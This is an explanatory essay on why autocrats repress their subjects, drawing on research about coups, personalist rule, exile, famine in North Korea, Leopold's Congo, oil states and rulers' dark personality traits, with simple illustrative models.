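The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the effect of security depends on what the ruler wants. *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe 1990) describes two extreme types. A tinpot wants the palaces, cars and Swiss bank accounts that come with office, and represses only as much as he must to stay in power. A totalitarian wants as much power over the population as he can get. A later chapter with the same title (Wintrobe 1998) lists the Shah of Iran, Ferdinand Marcos and Manuel Noriega of Panama as tinpots, and Nazi Germany and the Communist dictatorships as totalitarian.

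Both types get power from repression and loyalty, but they respond in opposite ways when loyalty grows, for example because the economy is booming. A much simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose a ruler's power equals his repression multiplied by his subjects' remaining loyalty, and each unit of repression loses him one unit of loyalty. If he starts with 100 units of loyalty and uses 20 units of repression, he has 80 units of loyalty left and a power of 20 × 80, or 1,600. Suppose this is just enough to keep him in office.

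| Goodwill at the start | Tinpot's repression | Tinpot's power | Totalitarian's repression | Totalitarian's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (boom) | about 15 | 1,600 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 20 | 1,600 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 (slump) | 40 | 1,600 | 40 | 1,600 |

In a boom the tinpot can reach 1,600 with less force, so he represses less. The totalitarian keeps adding force until the loyalty he loses outweighs what he gains. The boom gives him more goodwill, so he can add more force before he reaches that point, and he represses more. In the slump the two rulers behave identically, because 1,600 is now the most power anyone could get and the tinpot needs all of it. The tinpot also reacts more strongly to bad news than to good, raising repression by 20 units in the slump but cutting it by only about 5 in the boom.

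According to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's 1998 book, Wintrobe thinks the Shah fell because he made the classic tinpot mistake of relaxing repression when the economy got worse.

The evidence for the totalitarian half of the theory is weaker. Wintrobe wrote that two decades of rapid growth in China had not eased repression at all. Caplan (1999), an economist who reviewed the book, objected that this overlooks how much Mao's successors reduced the horrors of the Cultural Revolution. Stalin's record can support either side. He was surely more admired after winning the Second World War than before it. In the early 1950s his camps and labour colonies held about 2.5 million people, more than at any time in the 1930s, but he was having far fewer people shot.

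Muhammed Islam and Stanley Winer tested the theory across many countries in 2004, using scores for civil liberties and political rights. They found the expected pattern for tinpots when the economy shrank, but not when it grew. In tests like this, researchers who call a ruler totalitarian because he represses heavily can't then use his repression as evidence that totalitarians behave differently.

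### After protests and coups

The best-established finding in this field is that governments answer dissent with repression. Political scientists call this the "law of coercive responsiveness", and democracies follow it too, though usually with less violence. Researchers know less about whether the repression works. Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood (2021), in *Tenure through Tyranny?*, point out that most research on how long leaders stay in power has looked at institutions and the economy, with little attention to the struggle between governments and dissidents.

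The law fits the idea that rulers repress when they feel threatened. But Ritter and Conrad's work suggested that it explains little about preventive repression, which stops dissent before it starts.

A coup attempt is a clearer sign than a protest that a ruler is in danger. Curtice and Arnon (2020), in *Deterring threats and settling scores*, used data from 1980 to 2015 and found that governments respected physical integrity rights less after a coup attempt, whether it succeeded or failed. These rights protect people from political imprisonment, torture, disappearance and killing by the state. The effect lasted longer after failed attempts. Curtice and Arnon suggest that a ruler who has survived a coup attempt can't easily tell who supported it, so the retaliation lasts longer.

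Fear is only one explanation for this pattern. Curtice and Arnon think governments also want revenge, which would lead to violence even if the losers were no longer dangerous. Sudduth found that a ruler who has just seized power faces an unusually low risk of another coup, so a new junta may also be violent because it is unlikely to be stopped.

The choice of victims gives some support to the fear explanation. In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov studied Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 and found that repression rose most when plotters had overthrown a left-wing government. Unions and mass parties often backed such governments and could bring crowds onto the streets against the new rulers. But the plotters may also have been harsher because they hated the left more than their other opponents.

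Coups also change who governs and under what rules. *Differences matter*, which covers 1960 to 2010, found that respect for physical integrity rights fell when autocrats overthrew a democracy, but that the effect faded with time. In the first year after a successful coup, civilian-led autocracies were more repressive than military ones, which suggests that repression after coups doesn't come simply from having soldiers in charge.

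### When one man controls everything

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) found in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* that repression increased as dictators concentrated power in their own hands. This is evidence against the idea that security makes rulers gentler. If security had that effect, an autocrat with personal control of the army, the police and the ruling party should be among the mildest. Personalist dictatorships have also become more common. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that they made up 23% of autocracies in 1988 and 40% in 2010.

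Muammar Gaddafi's career shows how fear and personal power can grow together. He took over Libya in 1969 as chairman of a council of 12 officers, and by 1974 he had handed the premiership and his administrative duties to others. In 1975 some council members and several army officers tried to overthrow him. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, describes how he cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977, and filled sensitive army and security posts with men from his tribe and later his family. He ruled almost without restraint until 2011, and his government relied increasingly on torture and on killing people without trial.

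Timoneda and colleagues looked for the same pattern in dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They scored each ruler's personal control from 0 to 1. According to their *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, the average was 0.43 before a failed coup and 0.52 after. Promotion for loyalty increased most. Personal control did not rise in the years just before a failed coup, so the plotters were probably not reacting to a power grab already under way.

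The researchers then repeated the test with failed assassination attempts, which also frighten a ruler but reveal little about which of his colleagues are disloyal. Rulers' personal control dropped sharply after these attempts and then recovered slowly. Apparently, fear alone doesn't let a ruler concentrate power. He also needs his colleagues to be exposed, weakened or eager to prove their loyalty.

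A ruler with great personal power may still be insecure. Small groups of insiders can no longer easily replace him, but Geddes and her co-authors found that personalist leaders who do fall are much more likely to end up in exile, in prison or dead. Research on all autocracies between 1946 and 2010, summarised by PoliSciData, found that rivals rely more on assassination once a ruler's personal control is very high, because even a well-organised coup has become too risky.

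The decision rule from the start shows how a ruler can be less likely to fall and yet repress more. Suppose a ruler who shares power with a party committee could cut his risk of losing office by 3 percentage points by arresting a group of critics. If falling would be a loss of 50 to him, the arrests are worth 0.03 × 50, or 1.5. Their drawbacks amount to 2, so he leaves the critics alone. A personalist ruler is safer from day to day, and the same arrests would cut his risk by only 2 points. But falling would be a loss of 120 to him, because it would probably mean prison or death. The arrests are worth 2.4 to him, which is more than the drawbacks of 2, so he makes them. If he has no colleagues who could object, the drawbacks are probably lower too.

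So the link between personal power and repression refutes the simple idea that anything that makes a ruler harder to remove also makes him kinder, though fear can still drive cruelty. The link doesn't show how much of the extra repression comes from higher stakes and how much from having no one to tell the ruler no. Some of it may also arise because ruthless men are better at concentrating power.

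### The decline of political killing

For several decades many autocrats killed fewer people. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that this was because these rulers learned to control what people believed, rather than because they felt safer. They won flawed elections, kept the press friendly, and harassed opponents or charged them with invented crimes instead of jailing thousands. Open violence would have damaged the image they wanted, because a popular and competent leader shouldn't need it.

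Guriev and Treisman's *Spin Dictators* (2022) compares autocrats by when they took power. Of those who took power in the 1970s, 60% were "fear dictators", who ruled through open violence, and 13% were "spin dictators", who relied mainly on manipulation. In the 2000s cohort, 9% were fear dictators and 53% were spin dictators.

Treisman attributes the decline in killing by autocrats mainly to the growing drawbacks of violence. In Review of Democracy's *Democracy Depends on Those Who Are Harder to Fool* (2022), he points to education, trade, travel and the internet. Autocracies had almost no college graduates in 1950, but by 2010 graduates made up about 6% of their adult population. Educated people are harder to intimidate quietly, and modern economies need them. If this is right, rulers killed less because killing had become less advantageous, whether or not they felt safe.

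Rulers' behaviour when the manipulation stops working is better evidence about security. Guriev wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Vladimir Putin had turned to censorship and crude repression when his invasion of Ukraine went wrong, as Nicolás Maduro had in Venezuela after succeeding the more charismatic Hugo Chávez. Guriev called Putin's change a sign of weakness and said that Putin knew he was losing popularity. Opinion polls don't show such a loss. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that approval of Putin rose from about 70% just before the invasion to more than 80% a month later. But Russians who criticised the war risked prison, so Putin himself may not have known how far to trust the figure.

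It is unclear whether the decline in killing has lasted. Treisman (2025), in *Autocrats don't act like Hitler or Stalin anymore*, still describes manipulation as the typical method of modern autocrats, but cites a fall in killings and imprisonments only from the 1980s to the 2010s. Ekiert and Dasanaike (2024), in *The Return of Dictatorship*, argue that autocrats are again becoming less constrained and more repressive.

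A ruler's restraint can end quickly. President Samia Suluhu Hassan of Tanzania lifted a ban on opposition rallies in 2023. Before the election of October 2025, her government charged the main opposition leader with treason, and when protests broke out on election day, the security forces opened fire. The UN human rights office believed that hundreds of people had died. Less than three months later, Iran's security forces killed thousands of protesters. Both governments were facing crowds in the streets when they turned to killing, as the theory would predict. But we can't tell from two massacres whether the typical autocrat now kills more people than he did ten years ago.

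### Oil discoveries and near misses

Most of this evidence has the same weakness. Rulers who face coups and protests differ in many ways from rulers who don't, and their own brutality may have provoked the opposition. Some researchers have therefore looked for events that change a ruler's position partly by luck.

Finding oil is one such event. Bove and colleagues used oil discoveries and the amount of oil a country produced to study how a windfall affects repression. They found that it led autocrats to repress the public more and purge the elite less. In their model, the ruler must pay each member of the elite, but a large elite makes it harder for the masses to organise. He may purge some members to save their pay when money is short. A windfall makes revolution more tempting, as in selectorate theory, so he keeps his supporters and spends more on force.

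The outcome of an assassination attempt depends even more on luck. In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off near where he had been speaking. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed attempts to kill national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Attackers used their weapons in 251 cases and killed the leader in about a quarter of them. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt on one. Weaker evidence suggests that a failed attempt made democracy slightly less likely than no attempt at all.

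This is strong evidence that individual autocrats matter, but only indirect evidence about fear. Jones and Olken studied institutions and war, not torture or killing. A successful assassination also brings in a successor with fears of his own, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing a ruler from the effect of fear. To isolate fear, researchers would need to compare rulers whom someone had tried to kill with similar rulers whom nobody had attacked. That is difficult because assassins don't choose their targets at random.

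A ruler who survives an assassination attempt can react savagely. In July 1982 gunmen fired on Saddam Hussein's convoy in the town of Dujail. His security forces rounded up hundreds of residents, including women and children, and a court sentenced 148 men and boys to death. In 2006 an Iraqi court sentenced Saddam to death for these reprisals, and he was hanged that year.

### When exile stops being safe

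Augusto Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998 showed other former rulers that retiring abroad no longer guaranteed their safety. Krcmaric treats the arrest as a turning point. Before 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities were about as likely as other leaders to go into exile when they lost power. Since then, they have been about six times less likely than other leaders to do so.

A ruler who can no longer leave office safely should fight harder to stay. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), Krcmaric found that leaders who have committed atrocities now fight longer civil wars, but that leaders have also become less likely to begin mass atrocities. Both findings make sense if a ruler can still avoid the risk of prosecution by not committing atrocities.

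Suppose that a massacre would cut a ruler's risk of losing power from 20% to 10%, and that losing power would mean exile, which he counts as a loss of 30. His expected loss is 6 if he holds back and 3 if he orders the massacre, so he gains 3 from the killing. Now suppose that courts will pursue any fallen ruler who has committed a massacre, which raises his loss from 30 to 130. A ruler with a clean record has an expected loss of 6 if he holds back and 13 if he kills, so he holds back. A ruler who has already committed a massacre will face the courts if he falls, whether or not he kills again. His expected loss is 26 if he holds back and 13 if he kills again, so he gains 13 from the killing, over four times what he would gain without the courts.

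The case of Liberia's Charles Taylor showed other rulers that a promise of safe exile might not be kept. He gave up power in 2003 and moved to Nigeria, which had offered him asylum. In 2006 Nigeria handed him over for trial, and a UN-backed court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for his part in atrocities in Sierra Leone. Gaddafi refused to leave Libya in 2011, and rebels killed him.

Krcmaric's evidence is better than a simple comparison of safe and unsafe rulers, because one outside change affected guilty and innocent leaders differently. But many other things changed around the same time. Mass killing had been falling since the end of the Cold War, and rulers were not randomly assigned to a safe or a dangerous retirement.

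### Insecure leaders in the laboratory

Psychologists can assign insecurity at random, but only to people with very little power. In *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010), Jon Maner and Nicole Mead ran five experiments with university students as leaders of small groups. They told some leaders that their position was secure and others that they might lose it. Most leaders did what was best for the group. But leaders who scored high on a wish to dominate others, when their position was insecure, hid useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, or kept a talented member from having any influence. Leaders with little wish to dominate didn't do this even when their position was insecure.

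The effect disappeared when the group was competing against a rival group. Saddam similarly began to promote able generals during the war with Iran, but Stalin had able generals shot while he was preparing for a war.

Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen studied a different kind of insecurity in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009). In a survey of 90 working adults, the most aggressive people tended to be those who had powerful jobs but doubted their own competence. In an experiment, other volunteers wrote about a time when they had or lacked power, and about a time when they felt competent or incompetent. They then chose how loud a horn should sound when a student gave a wrong answer. Volunteers who had written about having power and feeling incompetent chose the loudest blasts, averaging about 71 decibels, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner. In a further study, praising such people for their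 leadership largely removed the aggression.

Neither paper seems to have had a large, direct replication by an independent team. Charleen Case and Maner reported similar results in *Divide and Conquer* (2014), where insecure leaders who wanted to dominate kept talented subordinates from talking to or bonding with one another. This behavior resembles coup-proofing, but the evidence comes from the same research group as Maner and Mead's paper. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large team of psychologists, repeated 100 studies from three leading journals and got a statistically significant result in only 36% of them. Maner and Mead's paper and Fast and Chen's appeared in two of those journals, but a year or two too late to be included.

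Even if the results are reliable, Fast and Chen's volunteers doubted their ability and were in no danger of losing a position, so we can learn little from them about a ruler who is confident in himself and afraid of his generals. Maner and Mead's design is closer to a dictator's situation, but the leaders in it risked only a temporary role in a group task, and the people they excluded came to no harm. A ruler has far more to lose, and he has police who will act on his fears. He also probably wants to dominate others, like the students who reacted badly to insecurity, so their behavior is probably the better guide to his.

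## What happens to people a ruler neither needs nor fears?

Even a suspicious ruler has many subjects who could not overthrow him and whose work brings him little. If fear drives repression, these people should be fairly safe from his police, but he may also have no reason to feed them.

How a ruler treats a group is likely to depend on whether he would lose money, work or military strength without it, and on whether its members could help remove him. The table gives rough predictions, drawn from selectorate theory and research on repression.

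| | Little threat to the ruler | Serious threat to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful to him** | He looks after them if willing work brings him more, and forces them to work if force brings him more | He pays them well while he needs them, and purges or replaces them when he can |
| **Not useful to him** | He neglects them | He buys them off if that is cheap, and otherwise expels, imprisons or kills them |

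How much a ruler needs or fears a group can change. Workers become less useful to him when their factory closes, and hungry people become more threatening when they gather in one place.

### Willing workers and forced ones

According to selectorate theory, a ruler has a reason to provide clinics even for powerless people, because healthy workers pay more tax. But he may get more by force. Suppose a free peasant produces 20 units a year and pays 6 in tax. A forced labourer works badly and produces only 12, but the ruler leaves him 3 to live on, spends 2 on guards and keeps 7. The ruler therefore prefers forced labour, even though output is 40% lower. If he had to spend 4 on guards, he would keep only 5 and prefer to tax the free peasant.

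Force therefore works best when guards can easily check the work and the workers can't leave. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar used the second condition to explain Russian serfdom. Russia had plenty of land and few people, so free peasants could have moved away or demanded better terms. The tsars needed the nobles to serve as officers, so they gradually tied peasants to the nobles' estates. A law code of 1649 let owners reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had fled. But scarce labour doesn't always lead to serfdom. After the Black Death, many peasants in Western Europe used their scarcity to bargain for more freedom. Domar accepted that the outcome also depended on whether the government would help landowners hold their workers.

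*Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), by Steven Hoch, examines the records of one large Russian estate. The serfs there ate well by the standards of European peasants at the time. Yet in two years in the 1820s, the estate's managers had about four-fifths of the adult men flogged. The owner would have lost labor if serfs starved, but they could still work after a flogging. One estate may not be typical, and some owners were much worse. In 1768 the authorities convicted a noblewoman, Darya Saltykova, of killing 38 of her serfs, after officials had ignored complaints about her for years. Historians generally treat her as an exception.

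Serfdom seems to have made Russia poorer. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (2018) that emancipation in 1861 substantially raised farm productivity and improved peasants' nutrition. But many nobles had opposed it, since they stood to lose more from a reduced share of the harvest than they would gain from its growth.

### Leopold's Congo

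King Leopold II's subjects in the Congo were also useful, but they fared far worse than most serfs. The pneumatic tyre created a huge demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo's forests. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how Leopold gave control of large areas in 1892 to two companies, Abir and Anversoise, in which he was a majority shareholder. Collecting rubber took little equipment or training, so output depended mainly on how many people the companies could force into the forest.

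Company agents counted the adult men in each village and demanded about 4 kg of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one area, collecting it took around 10 days out of every 14. Armed sentries, usually recruited from other parts of the Congo, took families hostage and flogged or killed men who fell short. The sentries had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it. Around a single post, agents imprisoned 44 village chiefs in July 1902.

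The company can gain by killing people whose work is valuable, because it needs the village but can do without any particular villager. Suppose 100 men deliver 2 kg each, half of what the company demands. If sentries shoot five of them and the other 95 then deliver the full 4 kg, the total rises from 200 kg to 380 kg.

Over time, this destroys the workforce. Abir had a 30-year contract and Anversoise a 50-year one, so both companies had some reason to keep villagers alive. Their agents had much less, because their pay depended on how much rubber they sent in. By 1905 the rubber was nearly exhausted, and both companies left the following year. A Russian noble, by contrast, usually expected to pass his serfs on to his children.

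Nobody knows how many people died, because there was no reliable count of the population before the 1920s. Lowes and Montero repeat an estimate of 10 million deaths between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. The demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson estimates that the population fell by about 1 million to 5 million. Hunger and disease probably killed many more people than bullets did, because men in the forest could not tend their fields and malnourished people caught sleeping sickness more easily.

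To measure the lasting harm, Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside the old company borders with those just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the two sides were similar beforehand. More than a century later, people inside had less education, less wealth and worse health. This is strong evidence that forced rubber collection did damage beyond that of colonial rule in general.

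*Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) presents its account of the king's two reigns as an alternative to explaining them by racism. Comparison with the neighbouring French Congo helps in judging that account. France was a democracy, yet it gave companies similar powers there, and they committed similar abuses. So the system did not depend on a king like Leopold. But the French case also suggests that a government's accountability at home does little for people it doesn't count as citizens, and racism helped determine who was counted as a citizen.

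### The North Korean famine

By the 1990s, the work of millions of North Koreans had lost most of its value to the state. The cities of the northeast made steel, chemicals and fertiliser with cheap Soviet oil and materials. When those supplies stopped, many factories fell idle. Between 60% and 70% of North Koreans relied on state rations. In the northeast, the rations became irregular and then largely stopped in 1994.

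Haggard and Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, estimate that 600,000 to 1 million people died in North Korea's famine, or 3% to 5% of the population. Andrew Natsios, a former American aid official, put the toll at 2 to 3 million in *The Politics of Famine in North Korea* (1999). He relied partly on a survey of refugees which implied that about 12% of people in North Hamgyong province had died. Haggard and Noland object that 2.5 million deaths nationally would mean an even higher death rate among vulnerable people elsewhere, although North Hamgyong was among the worst-hit provinces. Natsios had argued that the province was better off than its neighbours because people there could trade with China.

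Politics affected who ate. The North Korean government sorted families by background into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes. Class influenced people's jobs and where they could live, though it did not directly set their rations. From the late 1950s the state moved hostile families to remote areas, some of which later suffered badly, while core families were more likely to live in the capital, Pyongyang.

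The table compares official monthly rations per person with deaths among the relatives of refugees interviewed in China. A person needed about 11 kg of grain a month, by Haggard and Noland's lower estimate.

| Area | Ration, November 1997 | Ration, September 1998 | Relatives who had died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyongyang | 9.9 kg | 3.7 kg | 17% |
| South Hamgyong (northeast) | 6.7 kg | 1.3 kg | 32% |
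| Chagang (northern mountains) | 10.5 kg | 2.6 kg | 33% |
| All areas | 7.9 kg | 2.3 kg | 29% |

Refugees came disproportionately from hard-hit families, so their death rates are too high for the country as a whole. The ration figures also need caution, because they came from the government and begin only after some of the worst months. Chagang supposedly received the most food in November 1997, yet it had the highest death rate in the table.

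The leadership knew about the hunger. Hwang Jang-yop, a senior official who defected in 1997, said a colleague had told him in November 1996 that about 500,000 people had starved the year before, 50,000 of them party officials. In a speech that December, Kim Jong Il called food the most urgent problem. He complained that farmers were hiding grain and that the army was short of rice.

### Did the state abandon the northeast on purpose?

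Natsios argues that in 1994 the North Korean government cut off food shipments to four eastern provinces because they mattered less to its survival than the west did. The Wilson Center's *How Did the North Korean Famine Happen* summarises an event at which he said the region received no deliveries for two and a half years, though there he dated the decision to 1995. His evidence came largely from interviews with defectors, refugees, merchants and UN staff.

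Haggard and Noland regard much of this evidence as circumstantial. The transport system was breaking down, the northeast had a poor harvest, and farmers elsewhere were keeping grain back, so the government may have been unable to move enough food. Natsios himself also reports that death rates differed little between regions outside Pyongyang, which is odd if the state had singled out the northeast.

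Foreign aid is a better test, because donors could have shipped it directly to the east coast. The government insisted that it go to a western port, although it could hardly move food across the country, and denied that the east had special problems. No aid ship reached the northeastern port of Chongjin under the new arrangements until July 1997. In 1997 and 1998, only 18% of the World Food Programme's aid went to eastern ports, which served about a third of the population. As aid arrived, the government bought less food abroad and spent the savings on other things.

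In both accounts, the state favoured Pyongyang and kept food from people who needed it more, but the accounts differ on whether it deliberately abandoned a whole region. Haggard and Noland found no evidence that it set out to starve any particular group, with the likely exception of the roughly 200,000 people in its prison camps. They suspect deliberate starvation there because survivors described rations far below subsistence.

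Farmers had more leverage than factory workers because they could withhold food. In 1995 the state cut their annual grain ration from 167 kg to 107 kg. The following year about half the maize harvest went missing, and farmers had probably eaten or hidden much of it. The state later raised their rations, which Haggard and Noland think was an attempt to get more grain out of them.

But the northeast did pose some threat to the regime. In 1995 the secret police uncovered a coup plot in an army corps there, and Natsios attributes the plot to the famine. The state also actively hindered hungry people. It had long restricted the travel and private grain trade that could have kept them alive. In September 1997 Kim ordered every county to set up a camp for people caught away from home without a permit, many of whom had been looking for food.

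### Oil states that need few workers

A government funded by oil can do without most of its citizens' labour, yet the Gulf monarchies give their citizens free schooling, healthcare and often a government job. Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, when he overthrew his uncle, Francisco Macías Nguema. Oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per person, but a 2006 survey found that about three-quarters of the population was poor. Human Rights Watch reported in *Manna from Heaven?* (2017) that the government had spent only 2% to 3% of its budget on health and education in the years with data.

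Population size explains part of the difference, because pleasing fewer people costs less. But Equatorial Guinea has a small population too. In the mid-2000s, it and Saudi Arabia each produced very roughly half a barrel of oil a day per citizen, though foreign companies kept a larger share of the income in Equatorial Guinea.

Fear of revolt seems to matter more. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. In Equatorial Guinea, Macías had killed or driven abroad tens of thousands of people before Obiang took over, and few organisations that could have led a revolt survived. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because Qatar had almost no unrest in 2011 and still raised civil servants' pay by 60%.

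Older political ties may explain some of this generosity. Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that the ruling families of Kuwait and Qatar depended on merchants for money before oil. Once they had oil money, they paid the merchants to withdraw from politics. Obiang relied mainly on relatives and his own clan. Outside pressure also differed. Iraq claimed Kuwait in 1961, and Michael Herb argues in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that this threat helped persuade the emir to accept an elected parliament, which then demanded benefits for citizens. Obiang's foreign partners asked for much less. In 2004 US Senate investigators found that a Washington bank had managed up to $700 million for his government, his officials and his family.

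Foreign workers in the Gulf are strong evidence that being useful to a ruler isn't enough to protect people. They make up most of the workforce in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so the rulers need their labour more than citizens' labour. Yet employers have often withheld their wages and passports, and the state can deport those who protest. Citizens do far better because they have a recognised claim on the state. But the state can take that claim away, as Kuwait has done since 2024 by stripping tens of thousands of people of their citizenship.

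### When killing a group brings a profit

In some countries, people whose labour has little value risk being killed, not just neglected. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models a government's decision to kill members of a rival group. Killing them destroys their labour but leaves fewer people to share the country's wealth. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, labour is unproductive, society is polarised between groups, and institutions limit how much of the resource money the rulers can keep.

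In a much simplified example, a country has 60 people in the ruling group and 40 in a rival group, and each group receives oil money in proportion to its size. If the rulers kill 20 of the rivals, their own group's share rises from 60% to 75%.

| | Oil country | Farming country |
|---|---|---|
| Oil money | 100 | 10 |
| Tax that each rival pays the rulers | 0.2 | 1 |
| Rulers' gain in oil money from killing 20 rivals | 15 | 1.5 |
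| Rulers' loss in tax | 4 | 20 |
| Net result for the rulers | +11 | −18.5 |

If the rulers could already keep all the oil money, killing the rivals would gain them nothing and lose them some tax. The argument therefore applies only to a group that can claim a share, now or in the future, through votes, rebellion or control of the land where the oil lies. Rulers would neglect people with no such claim. But a group whose claim is too weak to enforce can be in danger, because the rulers have a motive to kill its members and the group can't stop them.

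Esteban and colleagues tested the model by comparing countries and by comparing ethnic groups, and both tests linked oil, gas and diamonds to mass killing, as the model predicts. The group-level test is useful because countries with oil differ from others in many ways. But mass killings are rare, and resources can also lead to killing by paying for armies and rebellions. Equatorial Guinea fits the model poorly because its worst killing took place under Macías, more than a decade before the oil boom, when the economy still depended on cocoa and the people who picked it.

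Needing people's labour doesn't reliably stop a ruler from killing them either. When the Herero people rose against German rule in South West Africa in 1904, the colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed destroying them, partly because the settlers needed them as herders and labourers. But the army commander, Lothar von Trotha, ordered his troops to drive the Herero into the desert or shoot them. Berlin later cancelled the order, and the colony put survivors to forced labour in camps, where many more died.

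### Is neglect the usual result?

Neglect describes the treatment of most people in Equatorial Guinea and, with qualifications, of hungry workers in northeastern North Korea. A ruler spends little on people who can look after themselves or whom he lets die. Neglect is less likely when helpless people depend on the state for their daily upkeep. Nazi Germany's killing of disabled people is the clearest example. In 1940 and 1941, doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes. These patients threatened nobody, and the regime regarded most of them as useless. A surviving document contains calculations of how much food and money their deaths would save. Hitler stopped the gassings after relatives and churchmen protested, but staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation.

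The Nazis killed disabled people partly to save money, but Nazi ideology also treated them as a danger to the nation's health. The prisoners whom Iran hanged in 1988 and the Armenians massacred around Deir ez-Zor in 1916 were also nearly powerless, but their rulers already regarded them as enemies. So a ruler may kill people who can't hurt him if he hates them or believes they are dangerous by nature.

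Nobody has counted how often rulers neglect powerless groups and how often they attack them. This would be hard to count because historians notice a massacre more readily than a province that never got a clinic. That bias suggests neglect is more common than the best-known cases imply. Neglect can also be as deadly as an attack. Even on Haggard and Noland's lower estimate, the North Korean famine killed nearly as many people as Stalin's police shot in 1937 and 1938.

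## How much does the ruler's own character still matter?

Neither fear nor usefulness explains every killing. Some rulers have destroyed groups that could neither hurt nor help them, while others in similar positions have not. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the rulers' own character explains part of the difference, and that people with unusually callous or cruel personalities contributed to some of the worst catastrophes in history.

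### Four dark traits

Althaus and Baumann call a person malevolent if he has a very high level of at least some of four traits, which psychologists call the dark tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends, with no concern for morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt.
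- Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain.

People high in one of these traits tend to be high in the others. The traits seem fairly stable through life, and genes influence them.

Only sadism leads directly to gratuitous cruelty. The other three traits make instrumental cruelty more likely, because a ruler who feels no distress at killing has one less reason not to do it. Two rulers in identical positions could therefore act differently even if neither enjoys killing.

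Malevolent people may be unusually common among rulers. Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power and fame, so they are more likely to seek high office. They may also be better at gaining it, especially in unstable countries without the rule of law. Althaus and Baumann add that dark traits correlate with support for political violence, so people with these traits may be drawn to ideologies that justify it.

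They accept that extremist ideologies have probably affected history much more than leaders' personalities have. But an ideology still leaves many decisions to the leader. Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm.

### Diagnosis from a distance

The best-known stories about dictators' sadism are often hard to confirm. After the July 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler had some of the plotters hanged and their deaths filmed. Althaus and Baumann quote his armaments minister, Albert Speer, as saying that Hitler loved the film and watched it again and again. But Speer was an unreliable witness, and Hitler's air force adjutant, Nicolaus von Below, later wrote that Hitler showed little interest in pictures of the executions. The claim that Mao enjoyed watching torture comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which many China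 specialists have criticised for its use of sources.

Another problem, which Althaus and Baumann concede, is that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. People who dealt with these leaders at the time often missed the signs. After meeting Stalin, Harry Truman had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements.

Psychologists can hardly ever test national leaders directly, as the Amsterdam research school ASCoR (2020) notes in its account of a study by Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros. Nai and Toros instead used ratings of 157 leaders by more than 1,800 experts on politics and elections. The experts gave autocrats higher scores than other leaders for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But the experts already knew how these leaders had behaved, and the 14 leaders classed as autocrats included men who had won competitive elections, such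 as Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu.

In *Nuclear psychopathy?* (2025), Smith, Graña and colleagues asked 149 experts to rate the psychopathic traits of 13 Cold War leaders. The experts' average ratings were reliable, and the high scorers came from very different political systems. But reliable ratings may still be wrong, because experts who have read the same biographies tend to agree.

### Different men in the same office

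We can see whether a change of ruler makes a difference without diagnosing the rulers. The Soviet Union and China each kept the same ruling party when their leaders changed.

| Ruler | What happened to his main rivals | Repression of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin | He had almost all of them killed | About 680,000 death sentences in 1937 and 1938 alone |
| Khrushchev | Beria was shot in 1953, later rivals lost their posts | A few thousand convictions for anti-Soviet speech |
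| Brezhnev | They lost their posts or retired | Fewer than 200 such convictions in an average year, and confinement in psychiatric hospitals |
| Mao | Liu Shaoqi died in detention, Lin Biao while fleeing | Several hundred thousand to two million deaths in the Cultural Revolution |
| Deng | They lost their posts | Thousands of executions in an anti-crime drive from 1983, and at least hundreds of deaths in Beijing in 1989 |

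The speed of change after Stalin died in March 1953 is strong evidence that he mattered. The party, the police and the Cold War remained, but within about a month his successors had cleared the arrested doctors, forbidden the police to torture prisoners and announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million people.

Yet Lavrentii Beria, who had run Stalin's police and tortured prisoners himself, was behind much of this. He can't have become kind in four weeks, but he needed allies and a better reputation, and he could now gain both by showing mercy.

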